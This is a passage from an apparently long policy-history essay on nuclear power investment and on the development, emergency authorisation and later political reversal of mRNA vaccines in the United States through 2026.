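By November 2026, 39 countries had backed the pledge, but little construction had followed in the countries that led it. *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, a sceptical review by the economist Quiggin (2026), found that the United States, Britain and France had together made one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell in England. *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that governments' targets worldwide include around 550 gigawatts for which nobody has proposed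 a specific project.

### The climate case for and against

The best argument for new reactors comes from models of a grid with almost no emissions. Nestor Sepulveda, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues compared nearly 1,000 cases in *The Role of Firm Low-Carbon Electricity Resources in Deep Decarbonization of Power Generation* (2018). In the zero-emission cases, having firm low-carbon plants available cut the cost of electricity by 10% to 62%. Without them, a country needs enough wind turbines, solar panels and storage to get through its worst windless weeks, and much of that equipment sits idle for the rest of the year.

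The saving is smaller where the wind and sun are more reliable. Gas plants that capture their carbon can also supply firm power, so the saving does not have to come from reactors. It also depends on what reactors cost. A model that assumes a new reactor will cost half as much as Vogtle may be accurate for later units, but nobody has yet shown this in the United States.

Opponents reply that renewable power is cheaper and faster to build. Green (2026) reports in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* that the 16 reactors connected between 2023 and 2025 had taken an average of 10.9 years to build. In 2025 solar and wind capacity grew by 669 gigawatts and nuclear capacity by 1.5 gigawatts. The gap in electricity output will be smaller, because solar and wind plants run at full power for much less of the year. If solar panels produce 15% of their theoretical maximum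 and wind turbines 30%, against 84% for reactors, the new solar and wind plants will still generate about 100 times as much electricity as the added nuclear capacity.

WISE International (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, adds that batteries have become much cheaper. They can now move solar power from noon to the evening at a reasonable price, but storing it from summer to winter is still far too expensive. So the opponents have the better case on how to cut emissions this decade, when most grids still have plenty of coal and gas to displace, while the case for firm power is stronger when it comes to cutting the last emissions. But a country that wants new reactors for the 2040s has to start them long before it knows what storage will cost by then.

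The two sides disagree less about existing reactors, whose owners have already paid the construction costs. The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025) calls life extension the most cost-effective way to produce low-emission electricity.

### Policy, money and output by 2023

| Nuclear capacity in operation (gigawatts) | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
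| World | 350.0 | 370.9 | 371.5 |
| United States | 96.3 | 101.2 | 95.8 |
| Japan | 43.2 | 42.6 | 11.0 |
| Germany | 21.3 | 20.5 | 0 |
| China | 2.2 | 10.1 | 53.2 |

Climate goals had their greatest effect on policy, from the American tax credits to the Dubai pledge, and some effect on investment. Investment in nuclear power nearly doubled in a decade to about $65 billion in 2023, according to the International Energy Agency's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025). But of the 52 reactors started since 2017, 48 were of Chinese or Russian design. China would probably have built many of its reactors even without a climate policy, because its demand for electricity was growing so fast.

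The first attempts to revive nuclear power hardly raised output. Outside China, nuclear capacity fell by 42 gigawatts between 2010 and 2023, although about half of the decline came from Japanese reactors that were idle rather than permanently closed.

The total would have been lower still without the rescues. The threatened reactors in New York and Illinois, together with Diablo Canyon, have a capacity of more than 8 gigawatts, nearly four times that of the two new reactors at Vogtle. Some might have stayed open without help, but climate policy probably did more for American nuclear output by preventing closures than by getting new reactors built.

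## 2020 to 2021: COVID-19, mRNA vaccines and emergency approval

In 2020 drug companies used mRNA to go from the genome of a new virus to an authorised vaccine in eleven months, whereas American utilities needed about ten years to build the reactors that climate policy had encouraged. More than three decades of research on the mRNA method had not produced an approved product. Nobody had banned mRNA vaccines, and by 2020 scientists had solved most of the technical problems. Developers mainly lacked money and a disease common enough to test a vaccine on.

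### How an mRNA vaccine works

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a virus, or part of one, so the body can respond faster to a real infection. Older vaccines contain a killed or weakened virus, a protein from its surface, or a harmless second virus that carries one of its genes. Manufacturers generally need large cultures of living cells to make these vaccines, which slows production when a new disease appears, as the Nobel Assembly (2023) explained when it awarded the prize in medicine to Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman.

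An mRNA vaccine causes the patient's cells to make a viral protein. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is the working copy of a gene that a cell reads when it builds a protein. Researchers pick the gene for a surface protein from the virus's genome. For the coronavirus, they pick the gene for the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. Enzymes in a tank copy that gene into mRNA, and the manufacturer encloses the mRNA in tiny particles of fat. After the injection, cells take in the particles, read the mRNA and make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The mRNA never enters the nucleus, where the cell keeps its DNA, and it soon breaks down.

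A company that wants a vaccine against a different virus changes the sequence and keeps most of the rest of the process.

### Why there was no product for three decades

In 1984 researchers showed that laboratory-made mRNA could direct the production of a protein. By 1993 they had tested an mRNA influenza vaccine in mice. But enzymes in the body quickly destroy unprotected RNA, and it does not easily enter cells. Laboratory-made mRNA also caused inflammation. According to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*, most companies that had worked on mRNA vaccines moved their money to other work in the 1990s because stable fatty particles to carry the mRNA were too expensive to make. Karikó, then at the University of Pennsylvania, had trouble persuading funders that her work mattered.

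In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023), Lalani, Nagar and colleagues searched American grants and contracts for work that led directly to the vaccines. They found $337 million in funding for such work between 1985 and 2019, in 2022 dollars, or less than $10 million a year. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out foreign and private money, as well as 603 health research grants, worth $5.9 billion, that were only indirectly related.

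### What was ready by 2020

Karikó and Weissman solved most of the inflammation problem in 2005. Human cells chemically modify some of the building blocks of their own RNA, but laboratory-made mRNA lacked these changes. The two researchers made several modified versions of the mRNA and gave them to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. The inflammatory response almost disappeared. They later found that cells made much more protein from the modified mRNA.

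Finding a way to deliver the RNA took longer. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Canada did much of the early work on lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that protect RNA and carry it into cells. In 2018 regulators approved the first drug to use them, which treats a rare nerve disease with a different kind of RNA than the vaccines use.

The spike protein was also a difficult target because it changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best against the shape it has beforehand. Researchers learned this from another virus, RSV, after a vaccine against it failed in 1966. They identified the right shape for the RSV protein in 2013 and for a coronavirus spike in 2016. Two small changes to the spike lock it in that shape, so in early 2020 vaccine designers already knew which version of the protein the mRNA should encode.

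Companies had also begun testing mRNA vaccines in people, starting with a rabies vaccine in 2013. The American government gave Moderna, which had no product on the market, $148 million to develop a vaccine against Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. But Zika cases fell sharply after 2016, leaving too few infections for a large trial.

COVID-19 therefore only partly explains the revival. Earlier research had lowered the cost, *C*, and the weight of the objections, *W*. Companies would probably have got an mRNA vaccine approved without a pandemic, though perhaps years later and for a smaller market.

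### From genome to authorisation

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Chinese scientists release the genome | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech start their large trials | 199 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first efficacy result | 304 |
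| 15 November | Moderna's monitoring board reports its first efficacy result | 310 |
| 8 December | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial | 333 |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 336 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine | 343 |

BioCentury recalled that when the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme, critics pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years to develop.

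Developers saved some of the time by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. A company usually finishes a small safety trial, studies the results and finds more money before it starts the next trial. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that developers mostly followed traditional practices, but overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all their phases in one continuous trial. Most of the added risk was financial, because a bad early result would have wasted the preparations for later phases, but volunteers also took on some risk by enrolling before some of the animal studies were complete.

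Companies also expanded their factories and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The government had agreed to buy doses in advance. By about November 2020 it had committed $2.48 billion to Moderna and $1.95 billion to Pfizer, according to *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials*, and in December it ordered another 100 million doses from each company. Pfizer would be paid only if the FDA authorised its vaccine. The synthetic fuel plants of the 1980s had needed high oil prices for a decade or more, while vaccine makers needed the pandemic to last only about a year.

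In late 2020, the pandemic sped up vaccine trials, which end when enough participants have fallen ill. Participants in the Pfizer-BioNTech placebo group fell ill at a rate of 73 per 1,000 a year, so the researchers counted 162 cases after following each person for an average of 46 days. With a disease a tenth as common, they would have needed about 15 months of follow-up or ten times as many people. The shock thus shortened the delivery time, *L*, as well as increasing the benefit. The Zika epidemic, by contrast, faded before anyone could test a vaccine.

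British and European regulators saved more time on both vaccines through rolling review, reading each batch of data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

Production was slower than promised. Moncef Slaoui, the scientific head of Warp Speed, had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged about ten times too high.

Warp Speed was probably more important to Moderna than to Pfizer. The American government spent $1.7 billion on Moderna's clinical trials, while Pfizer and BioNTech funded their own trial, with German government support for BioNTech, and had results first. From the start of the pandemic to March 2022, the American government spent $31.6 billion on the two vaccines, about 94 times its total for the previous 35 years. Lalani and colleagues attribute $29.2 billion of this to purchases of 2 billion doses. The government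 ordered half of those doses for donation abroad in 2021, when it already knew that the vaccine worked.

### The two trials

Both trials randomly assigned volunteers to two injections of vaccine or placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers assessing them knew who had received the vaccine.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants randomised | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
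| COVID-19 cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| COVID-19 cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 95% interval | 90.3% to 97.6% | 89.3% to 96.8% |

Efficacy is the proportion by which the vaccine lowers the rate of illness:

efficacy = 1 − (rate in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group)

In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, there were 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years in the vaccine group and 72.9 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large. NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) had already reported 90 cases in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group in the first analysis of Moderna's trial.

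The trials left other questions open. They counted people with symptoms, so they could not show how well the vaccines prevented infection without symptoms, and nobody knew how long protection would last. With about 19,000 vaccine recipients followed for a median of two months, the Pfizer-BioNTech trial had a more than 83% chance of detecting a side effect that affected one person in 10,000, but only about a 17% chance of detecting one that affected one in 100,000. Doctors later identified myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, as a rare side effect, mostly in young men. *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults* describes the serious reactions to mRNA vaccines as rare and predominantly nonfatal, though they contributed to a later loss of public trust.

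### What emergency authorisation requires

An emergency authorisation lets Americans use an unlicensed medical product while a declared emergency lasts. The law sets a much lower standard of evidence for it than for full approval, but the FDA asked for more than the legal minimum for the COVID-19 vaccines.

| | Emergency authorisation | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it works | Reasonable to believe that it may be effective | Substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials |
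| Risks | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Shown to be safe for its intended use |
| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative | Not part of the test |
| Duration | Until the emergency declaration ends or the FDA withdraws it | No fixed end |

In October 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers that it expected at least 50% efficacy in a large trial and a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Most serious reactions to earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks. President Trump objected to the guidance because two months of follow-up ruled out a decision before the election on 3 November.

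Companies had to continue their trials and report serious side effects after authorisation, while government agencies monitored vaccinated people. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that no data beyond two months after vaccination existed when regulators first authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The FDA gave it full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up and a detailed review of its manufacture, and approved Moderna's the following January.

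Authorisation also made some of the missing evidence harder to collect. Once a vaccine is available and known to work, researchers can hardly ask people to stay on a placebo. As *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out, vaccinating the placebo groups made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

In March 2020 the FDA had used the same law to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was much weaker, mainly laboratory experiments and small, poorly controlled studies. In June a large British trial, RECOVERY, found no benefit. Within 28 days, 27% of the patients who received the drug had died, compared with 25% of those who received usual care. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days, citing the lack of benefit and the risk of heart problems.

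The urgency and the law were similar in March and December. The vaccines had far better evidence because their makers had run large trials and the FDA had publicly committed to a higher standard before the results arrived.

### Challenge trials, which came too late

A March 2020 paper, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed infecting healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 who were already likely to catch the virus. Researchers would first find a dose that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then vaccinate some volunteers, give others a placebo, and expose both groups to the virus while keeping them isolated.

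A challenge trial can be very small. Fewer than 1% of the placebo recipients in the main Pfizer-BioNTech analysis became ill with COVID-19. If a challenge infects half of the unvaccinated volunteers, 50 of them provide about as many cases as 2,700 placebo recipients did in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial.

The main ethical objection was that doctors would be giving healthy people a disease with no reliable cure and unknown long-term effects. Volunteers could consent to the risk, but nobody could tell them exactly how large it was. Supporters replied that society lets people take comparable risks for others, such as donating a kidney, and that many more people would die if vaccines were delayed. A scientific objection was that a trial in a few dozen young adults could not show how well a vaccine protects old people and would miss most rare side effects, so regulators would still have wanted safety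 data from thousands of people.

The British government commissioned work on a challenge trial in 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first volunteers entered the study on 6 March 2021, nearly three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. The researchers, who were not testing a vaccine, put a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 people aged 18 to 30 and kept them in quarantine for at least 14 days.

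Two of the volunteers already had antibodies. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the other 34 developed a sustained infection, mostly with mild symptoms, and that none became seriously unwell. This supports the claim that the short-term risk to carefully screened young adults was low, but 18 infections are too few to rule out a serious complication that affects one person in a hundred.

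AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner. It blames the delay on ethical norms and the review boards that enforce them. A company that ran such trials without permission would have risked its reputation and perhaps its survival.

Practical obstacles to challenge trials were at least as important. Researchers had to grow a suitable strain of the virus to medical standards, prepare isolation rooms and establish a safe dose, which took most of a year in Britain. The virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials produced an answer in under four months. The need for a vaccine was enormous, but challenge trials offered much less extra benefit, and they could have been useful in time only if researchers had prepared for them before the pandemic.

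### How many deaths the vaccines averted

Nobody can observe how many people would have died without vaccines, so every estimate of the deaths they averted depends on a model. In the best-known study, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and ran it again without vaccines. Using official death counts, they estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) to account for those that countries had failed to record.

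The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many countries lifted restrictions because most of their people had been vaccinated, and they would probably have kept some in place otherwise. The assumption therefore tends to exaggerate the number of deaths the vaccines prevented. However, longer restrictions would also have done harm, and avoiding them was another benefit of the vaccines.

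In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier work for relying on strong assumptions. They estimated that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, even though their study covers nearly four years. Their estimate also depends on assumptions, particularly about how deadly infection was and how well the vaccines worked. The two studies differ too much for their average to be meaningful, but both estimates of deaths averted are in the millions.

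The vaccines were worth their cost on either estimate. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimated that developing and delivering them worldwide cost $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion for advance purchases. Using Watson's model, they found a return of about $60 to $809 per dollar, depending on how they valued health. They credited the vaccines with 353 million extra years of life, about 24 times the 14.8 million that Ioannidis and colleagues calculated. Dividing the lowest return by 24 still leaves about $2.50 in benefits for each dollar of first-year costs.

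Access to vaccines was very unequal. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of 40% vaccination coverage.

All these figures cover all COVID-19 vaccines, so they overstate what the revival of mRNA achieved. Britain authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a harmless carrier virus, on 30 December 2020, less than three weeks after the FDA's first mRNA authorisation. Without mRNA, many people would have received another vaccine, though often later or with weaker protection. The loss would have been greatest in countries such as the United States, where about 92% of fully vaccinated people had received an mRNA vaccine.

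## 2021 to 2026: what happened to mRNA vaccines after the emergency

About 70% of Americans completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccination, but only 17% took the updated booster that followed in autumn 2022. Sales of the vaccines collapsed the next year. In 2025 the American government, which had paid for much of the revival, began cancelling its research on new mRNA vaccines. But the government's drug regulator approved the first mRNA flu vaccine in August 2026, and that month Moderna and Merck announced that an mRNA treatment for skin cancer had succeeded in a large trial.

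### Falling demand

COVID-19 was the underlying cause of about 417,000 American deaths in 2021, 187,000 in 2022 and 50,000 in 2023. By then nearly everyone had some immunity from vaccination, infection or both, so another dose benefited a healthy adult much less than the first had. About 23% of American adults took the 2024–25 version of the vaccine.

Moderna's revenue peaked at $19.3 billion in 2022, then fell to $6.8 billion in 2023, $3.2 billion in 2024 and about $1.9 billion in 2025, equivalent to halving every 11 months. The rise in oil prices after 1973 took nearly twice as long to halve in the 1980s. Pfizer's sales of its COVID-19 vaccine fell from $37.8 billion in 2022 to $5.4 billion in 2024. Both companies' sales fell more than the need for vaccines did, because governments had ordered more doses in 2021 and 2022 than people took.

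The American public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. The vaccines stayed on the market because their authorisations depended on a separate declaration. That autumn the federal government, which had paid no more than about $30 a dose, stopped buying doses for the whole population. The companies lost a customer that had bought hundreds of millions of doses, and they set list prices of $120 or more, mostly for insurers to pay.

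### Mandates

In September 2021 President Biden announced that firms with at least 100 workers would have to require vaccination or weekly tests. The Supreme Court blocked this rule in January 2022 but let a mandate for health workers stand. The armed forces discharged more than 8,000 people who refused the vaccine before Congress ended the military mandate.

France and Austria went further. When France announced in July 2021 that people would need a health pass to enter cafés and board trains, nearly a million booked a vaccination within a day, and large protests followed. Austria made vaccination compulsory for all adults in February 2022, suspended the law about a month later and repealed it that summer without having fined anyone.

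The reaction in the United States outlasted the mandates. In April 2025, almost two years after the emergency ended, Idaho passed the first state law against vaccine mandates in both businesses and schools. Axios' *Idaho restricts vaccine mandates* (2025) links the law to the distrust that helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, become health secretary that year.

### The cancellations of 2025

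The first large cut was to bird flu vaccine funding. The H5N1 virus had spread to hundreds of American cattle herds and infected dozens of people, and the Biden administration had promised Moderna $766 million to develop mRNA vaccines against flu strains that might cause a pandemic. The agreement also gave the government the right to buy doses in advance. Kennedy's department cancelled it in May 2025. According to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*, a spokesman called further investment "not scientifically or ethically justifiable" but cited no published analysis.

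On 5 August 2025 HHS, the federal health department, announced it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to BARDA, the agency that prepares medical defences against epidemics and biological attacks. BARDA would start no new mRNA projects, and the firm that manages its investments would buy no more shares in mRNA companies.

Among the 22 projects, HHS named only two contracts that it was terminating outright, with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech. It removed the mRNA work from three others, restructured several joint projects with the Defense Department and turned down proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others that it had not yet funded. It allowed two late-stage projects to finish. In Axios's *Trump admin pulls funding for new mRNA vaccines*, Moderna said it knew of no new cancellation and had had no active work with BARDA since May.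 The funding cut was small compared with the $31.6 billion that the government had spent on the two COVID-19 vaccines, and it mattered mostly for vaccines that no company would develop with its own money.

Mandates and party loyalty do not fully predict who objected to the August decision. Its opponents included three officials from Trump's first administration: Rick Bright, who ran BARDA; Chris Meekins, a biodefence official; and Jerome Adams, the surgeon general. Adams predicted that people would die as a result, BioPharm International (2025) reported.

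### Kennedy's reasons and the replies

Kennedy's main claim was that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". Protection against infection does fade within months, but the Stanford physician Jake Scott replied that no vaccine against COVID-19, flu or RSV blocks infection for long, and that nobody had expected one to. The vaccines are meant to prevent severe illness, and Roll Call's *HHS phases out mRNA vaccine trials for COVID-19, bird flu* cites research that put their effectiveness against serious illness or death above 90%. That figure comes from the early years, and later doses added less because most recipients already had some protection.

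He also said that the technology's risks outweighed its benefits against respiratory viruses. KFF Health News cites a study of 2.5 million people who had received Pfizer's vaccine, in which about 2 per 100,000 developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. COVID-19 itself causes 10 to 105 cases per 100,000. The rate after vaccination was higher in young men, at about 11 per 100,000 among those aged 16 to 29 in the same study. The case for another dose is therefore weak for a healthy man of 20 who has already had COVID-19 twice. But that affects whom to vaccinate, and has little bearing on whether to develop a vaccine against a flu virus to which almost nobody is immune.

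Kennedy's remaining claims were that the vaccines had helped to drive the virus's evolution and could not keep up with it. Any immunity, including immunity from infection, favours variants that can evade it, but the Alpha and Delta variants both appeared before most countries had vaccinated anyone. The evidence is against his claim that the vaccines could not keep up. Bright estimated that a flu vaccine grown in eggs or cells can take ten months from the genetic sequence of a new strain, whereas Park (2026), in *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*, gives about six weeks for an mRNA version.

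HHS preferred vaccines made from whole viruses and had put $500 million into them. KFF Health News reports that manufacturers had largely abandoned this method by the 1980s, after it caused seizures in children. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told Michigan Public that defunding mRNA vaccine research might be the most dangerous public health judgment he had seen in 50 years (*Public health experts dismayed by RFK Jr.'s defunding of mRNA vaccine research*).

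### Narrower approvals and a court ruling

In May 2025 the FDA's leaders announced that they would approve COVID-19 boosters mainly for people over 65 and for younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. They wanted new placebo-controlled trials in healthy younger people. A week later Kennedy withdrew the federal recommendation that healthy children and pregnant women get the vaccine. On 27 August the FDA issued approvals that followed the new limits and revoked the remaining emergency authorisations.

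The age limit itself was not extreme, since Britain's health service was offering that autumn's booster only to people over 75, care home residents and people with weak immune systems. Anyone else in Britain could still buy a dose at a pharmacy, because the restriction covered only what the state would pay for. The FDA limited the licence itself, so a healthy American of 40 needed a doctor or pharmacist willing to provide the vaccine outside its licensed use.

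Kennedy had also dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the expert panel that recommends vaccines, and chosen new ones. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended 13 of the new appointments, every vote the new panel had taken and a shorter childhood vaccine schedule issued in January, according to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026). Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the law on how agencies change policy. CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court* explains that the government had to restore, at least temporarily, the recommendations in force when Kennedy took office. The administration promised to appeal, and in August President Trump signed an order reviving the attempt to shorten the schedule, according to Alvarado's *Trump signs order seeking to upend childhood vaccine schedule* (2026). The ruling did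 not restore the cancelled research, which was outside the case.

### State bills

Legislators introduced at least three dozen proposals against mRNA vaccines in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *mRNA vaccine skepticism sparks wave of proposed restrictions*. Axios' *States push fight against mRNA vaccines* (2025) reported that an Iowa bill to penalise people who gave the injections had passed a subcommittee, but no state had enacted a ban by March 2025.

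State bills on mRNA vaccines also failed in the following session. The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) counts 17 bills mainly about mRNA between August 2025 and July 2026, none of which advanced beyond introduction. Ten would have banned the vaccines completely, and two of those would have classed them as weapons of mass destruction.

Idaho legislators kept trying to restrict mRNA vaccines. Senator Brandon Shippy proposed barring children and pregnant women from receiving them for two years while the state reviewed their safety. The head of the Idaho Medical Association told the Idaho Statesman, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that this would take a treatment away from people who wanted it. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1346* (2026) would have imposed a moratorium on some uses of "human gene therapy products", although mRNA vaccines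 do not alter anyone's genes. An opponent who testified to the Idaho Legislature (2026) pointed out that the ban under discussion exempted treatments for cancer and genetic disorders, so its sponsors were evidently willing to accept the technology for treating cancer.

Most of the vaccine laws that did pass went the other way. Eleven states and the District of Columbia enacted 14 measures to rely less on ACIP, so that insurers would still cover vaccines the federal panel might drop, or pharmacists could still give them. Nearly all of these places had Democratic governments.

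### The flu vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva. Moderna had compared it with ordinary flu vaccines in more than 40,000 people over 50, and the agency said this comparison "does not reflect the best-available standard of care". The objection had some merit, because American guidelines recommend a stronger flu vaccine for people over 65. About a week later, after meeting with the company, the FDA agreed to review the vaccine. An FDA advisory panel supported it unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*, and the agency approved it on 5 August, exactly a year after the BARDA cancellations.

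In a trial, people who received mFlusiva were 26.6% less likely to get flu than those who received a standard vaccine (Shroff, 2026, *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*). If the standard vaccine prevents 40% of cases in a given winter, mFlusiva would prevent about 56%. The FDA gave it full approval for ages 50 to 64. Its approval for older people is provisional, and Moderna has to run another study. The trial is direct evidence against Kennedy's claim that mRNA vaccines do not work against flu.

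The federal government also kept buying COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave Pfizer contracts worth about $1.24 billion, according to *CDC Awards Pfizer $1.24 Billion for Updated Covid Vaccines* (Kyrylenko, 2026). The article, in the conservative magazine The New American, called the purchase a blow to Kennedy's own movement.

### Cancer

The cancer treatment, intismeran, works on the same principle as the vaccines. After doctors remove the tumour, Moderna and its partner Merck look for mutations that make the cancer's proteins differ from those of healthy cells. They then make an mRNA for that patient alone, encoding up to 34 of the altered proteins. The patient's immune system learns to attack any cancer cells the surgeon missed.

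*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports a trial of 1,137 people whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery. All received pembrolizumab, a standard immune drug. Two-thirds also received the vaccine, intismeran, and the rest received a placebo.

| | Intismeran and pembrolizumab | Placebo and pembrolizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% |
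| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% |

The vaccine therefore prevented a recurrence or death within two years for about one patient in eight. The groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving their injections. Vaccinated patients did better after that, as expected from a treatment that slowly trains the immune system. It is too early to know whether they live longer. Moderna's shares still fell 21% when the companies released these figures in October. An earlier, smaller trial had raised investors' hopes, and analysts at RBC Capital Markets pointed out that giving immune drugs before surgery may work about as well for less money.

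### Factories and foreign programmes

Moderna had about 830 employees at the end of 2019 and 5,800 at the end of 2024, before it began cutting jobs. It has built factories in Britain and Australia, each able to make about 100 million doses a year, under ten-year agreements with the two governments. This workforce and manufacturing capacity form a firmer base than the Synthetic Fuels Corporation left when it closed, and less of that base depends on Washington. For the third quarter of 2026, Moderna (2026) reported revenue of $1.3 billion and a profit of $0.2 billion. El Español's *Moderna logra su primer beneficio trimestral desde 2024 y eleva previsiones* (2026) reports that the European Union had ordered up to 24 million doses of Moderna's RSV vaccine. However, autumn is always the company's best season, and its full-year forecast implies revenue about an eighth of the 2022 peak.

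Other funders have taken up part of the abandoned research on bird flu. Sinergium, an Argentine company in a World Health Organization programme, is testing an mRNA vaccine and would share the design with about a dozen producers in middle-income countries. India has invited proposals for another. In December 2025, CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to pay up to $54 million for the final trial of Moderna's candidate vaccine. This funding allows the trial to go ahead, but it is only 7% of the sum the United States withdrew and does not reserve doses for Americans.

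### Three explanations for the reversal

The simplest explanation is that the need for the vaccines shrank, which is almost enough to explain the fall in doses and revenue. Demand fell everywhere, including in countries with no organised opposition to mRNA. By mid-January 2024 the median EU country had given that season's booster to only about 11% of people over 60, whereas around 40% of Americans over 65 got theirs. Low uptake is therefore poor evidence of a backlash. But the lower need for COVID-19 boosters cannot explain why the government dropped a bird flu vaccine while the virus was spreading on American farms.

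The second explanation is speed and compulsion. NPR reported for Michigan Public, without qualification, that mandates turned people against the technology. In a 2024 comparison of American states, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards found that uptake of boosters and flu vaccines was later lower in states that had imposed mandates than in states that had banned them. States differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

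The timing fits less well, because in December 2020, nine months before Biden's employer mandate, 42% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats told the health research group KFF that they would probably or definitely refuse a vaccine. Haste and compulsion did not have the same result abroad, either. Britain authorised an mRNA vaccine before the United States did and then invited Moderna to build a factory. France imposed a Covid pass that was much broader than any American rule, and no French government has turned against mRNA.

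Party politics explains more of what is distinctive about the United States. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Republicans who told Gallup it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52% to 26%, while the share of Democrats fell only from 67% to 63%. In a 2025 KFF poll, 73% of Republicans trusted Kennedy for reliable information about vaccines, while about half trusted the CDC. Trust can also depend on who is in office. In the summer of 2020, about four in five Democrats said they would take a vaccine. That share fell to 53% in September, when Trump was promising one before the election, and then recovered.

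The party could have taken a different position. Trump had started Operation Warp Speed and once called the vaccines a "modern-day miracle" (The Washington Post, *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts*, 2025). The three causes probably worked together. Mandates gave opponents a grievance, and one party took it up. By 2025, so few people wanted another dose that acting on the grievance carried little political risk. The closest European parallel is Slovakia, where a government commissioner demanded a ban on mRNA vaccines in 2024. He too came from the governing coalition, not from the health service.

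### Why telehealth rules survived

Before 2020, Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, usually paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for it. The government waived this rule in March 2020. Nearly half of Medicare patients used telehealth that spring, and by late 2023 about one in eight used it in a given quarter. The emergency need for telehealth had shrunk about as much as the demand for boosters.

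Congress nevertheless kept renewing the waiver. It lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, but Congress restored it with retroactive payment and, in February 2026, extended it to the end of 2027. It is still temporary for most kinds of care, partly because a permanent change would look more expensive in official budget estimates.

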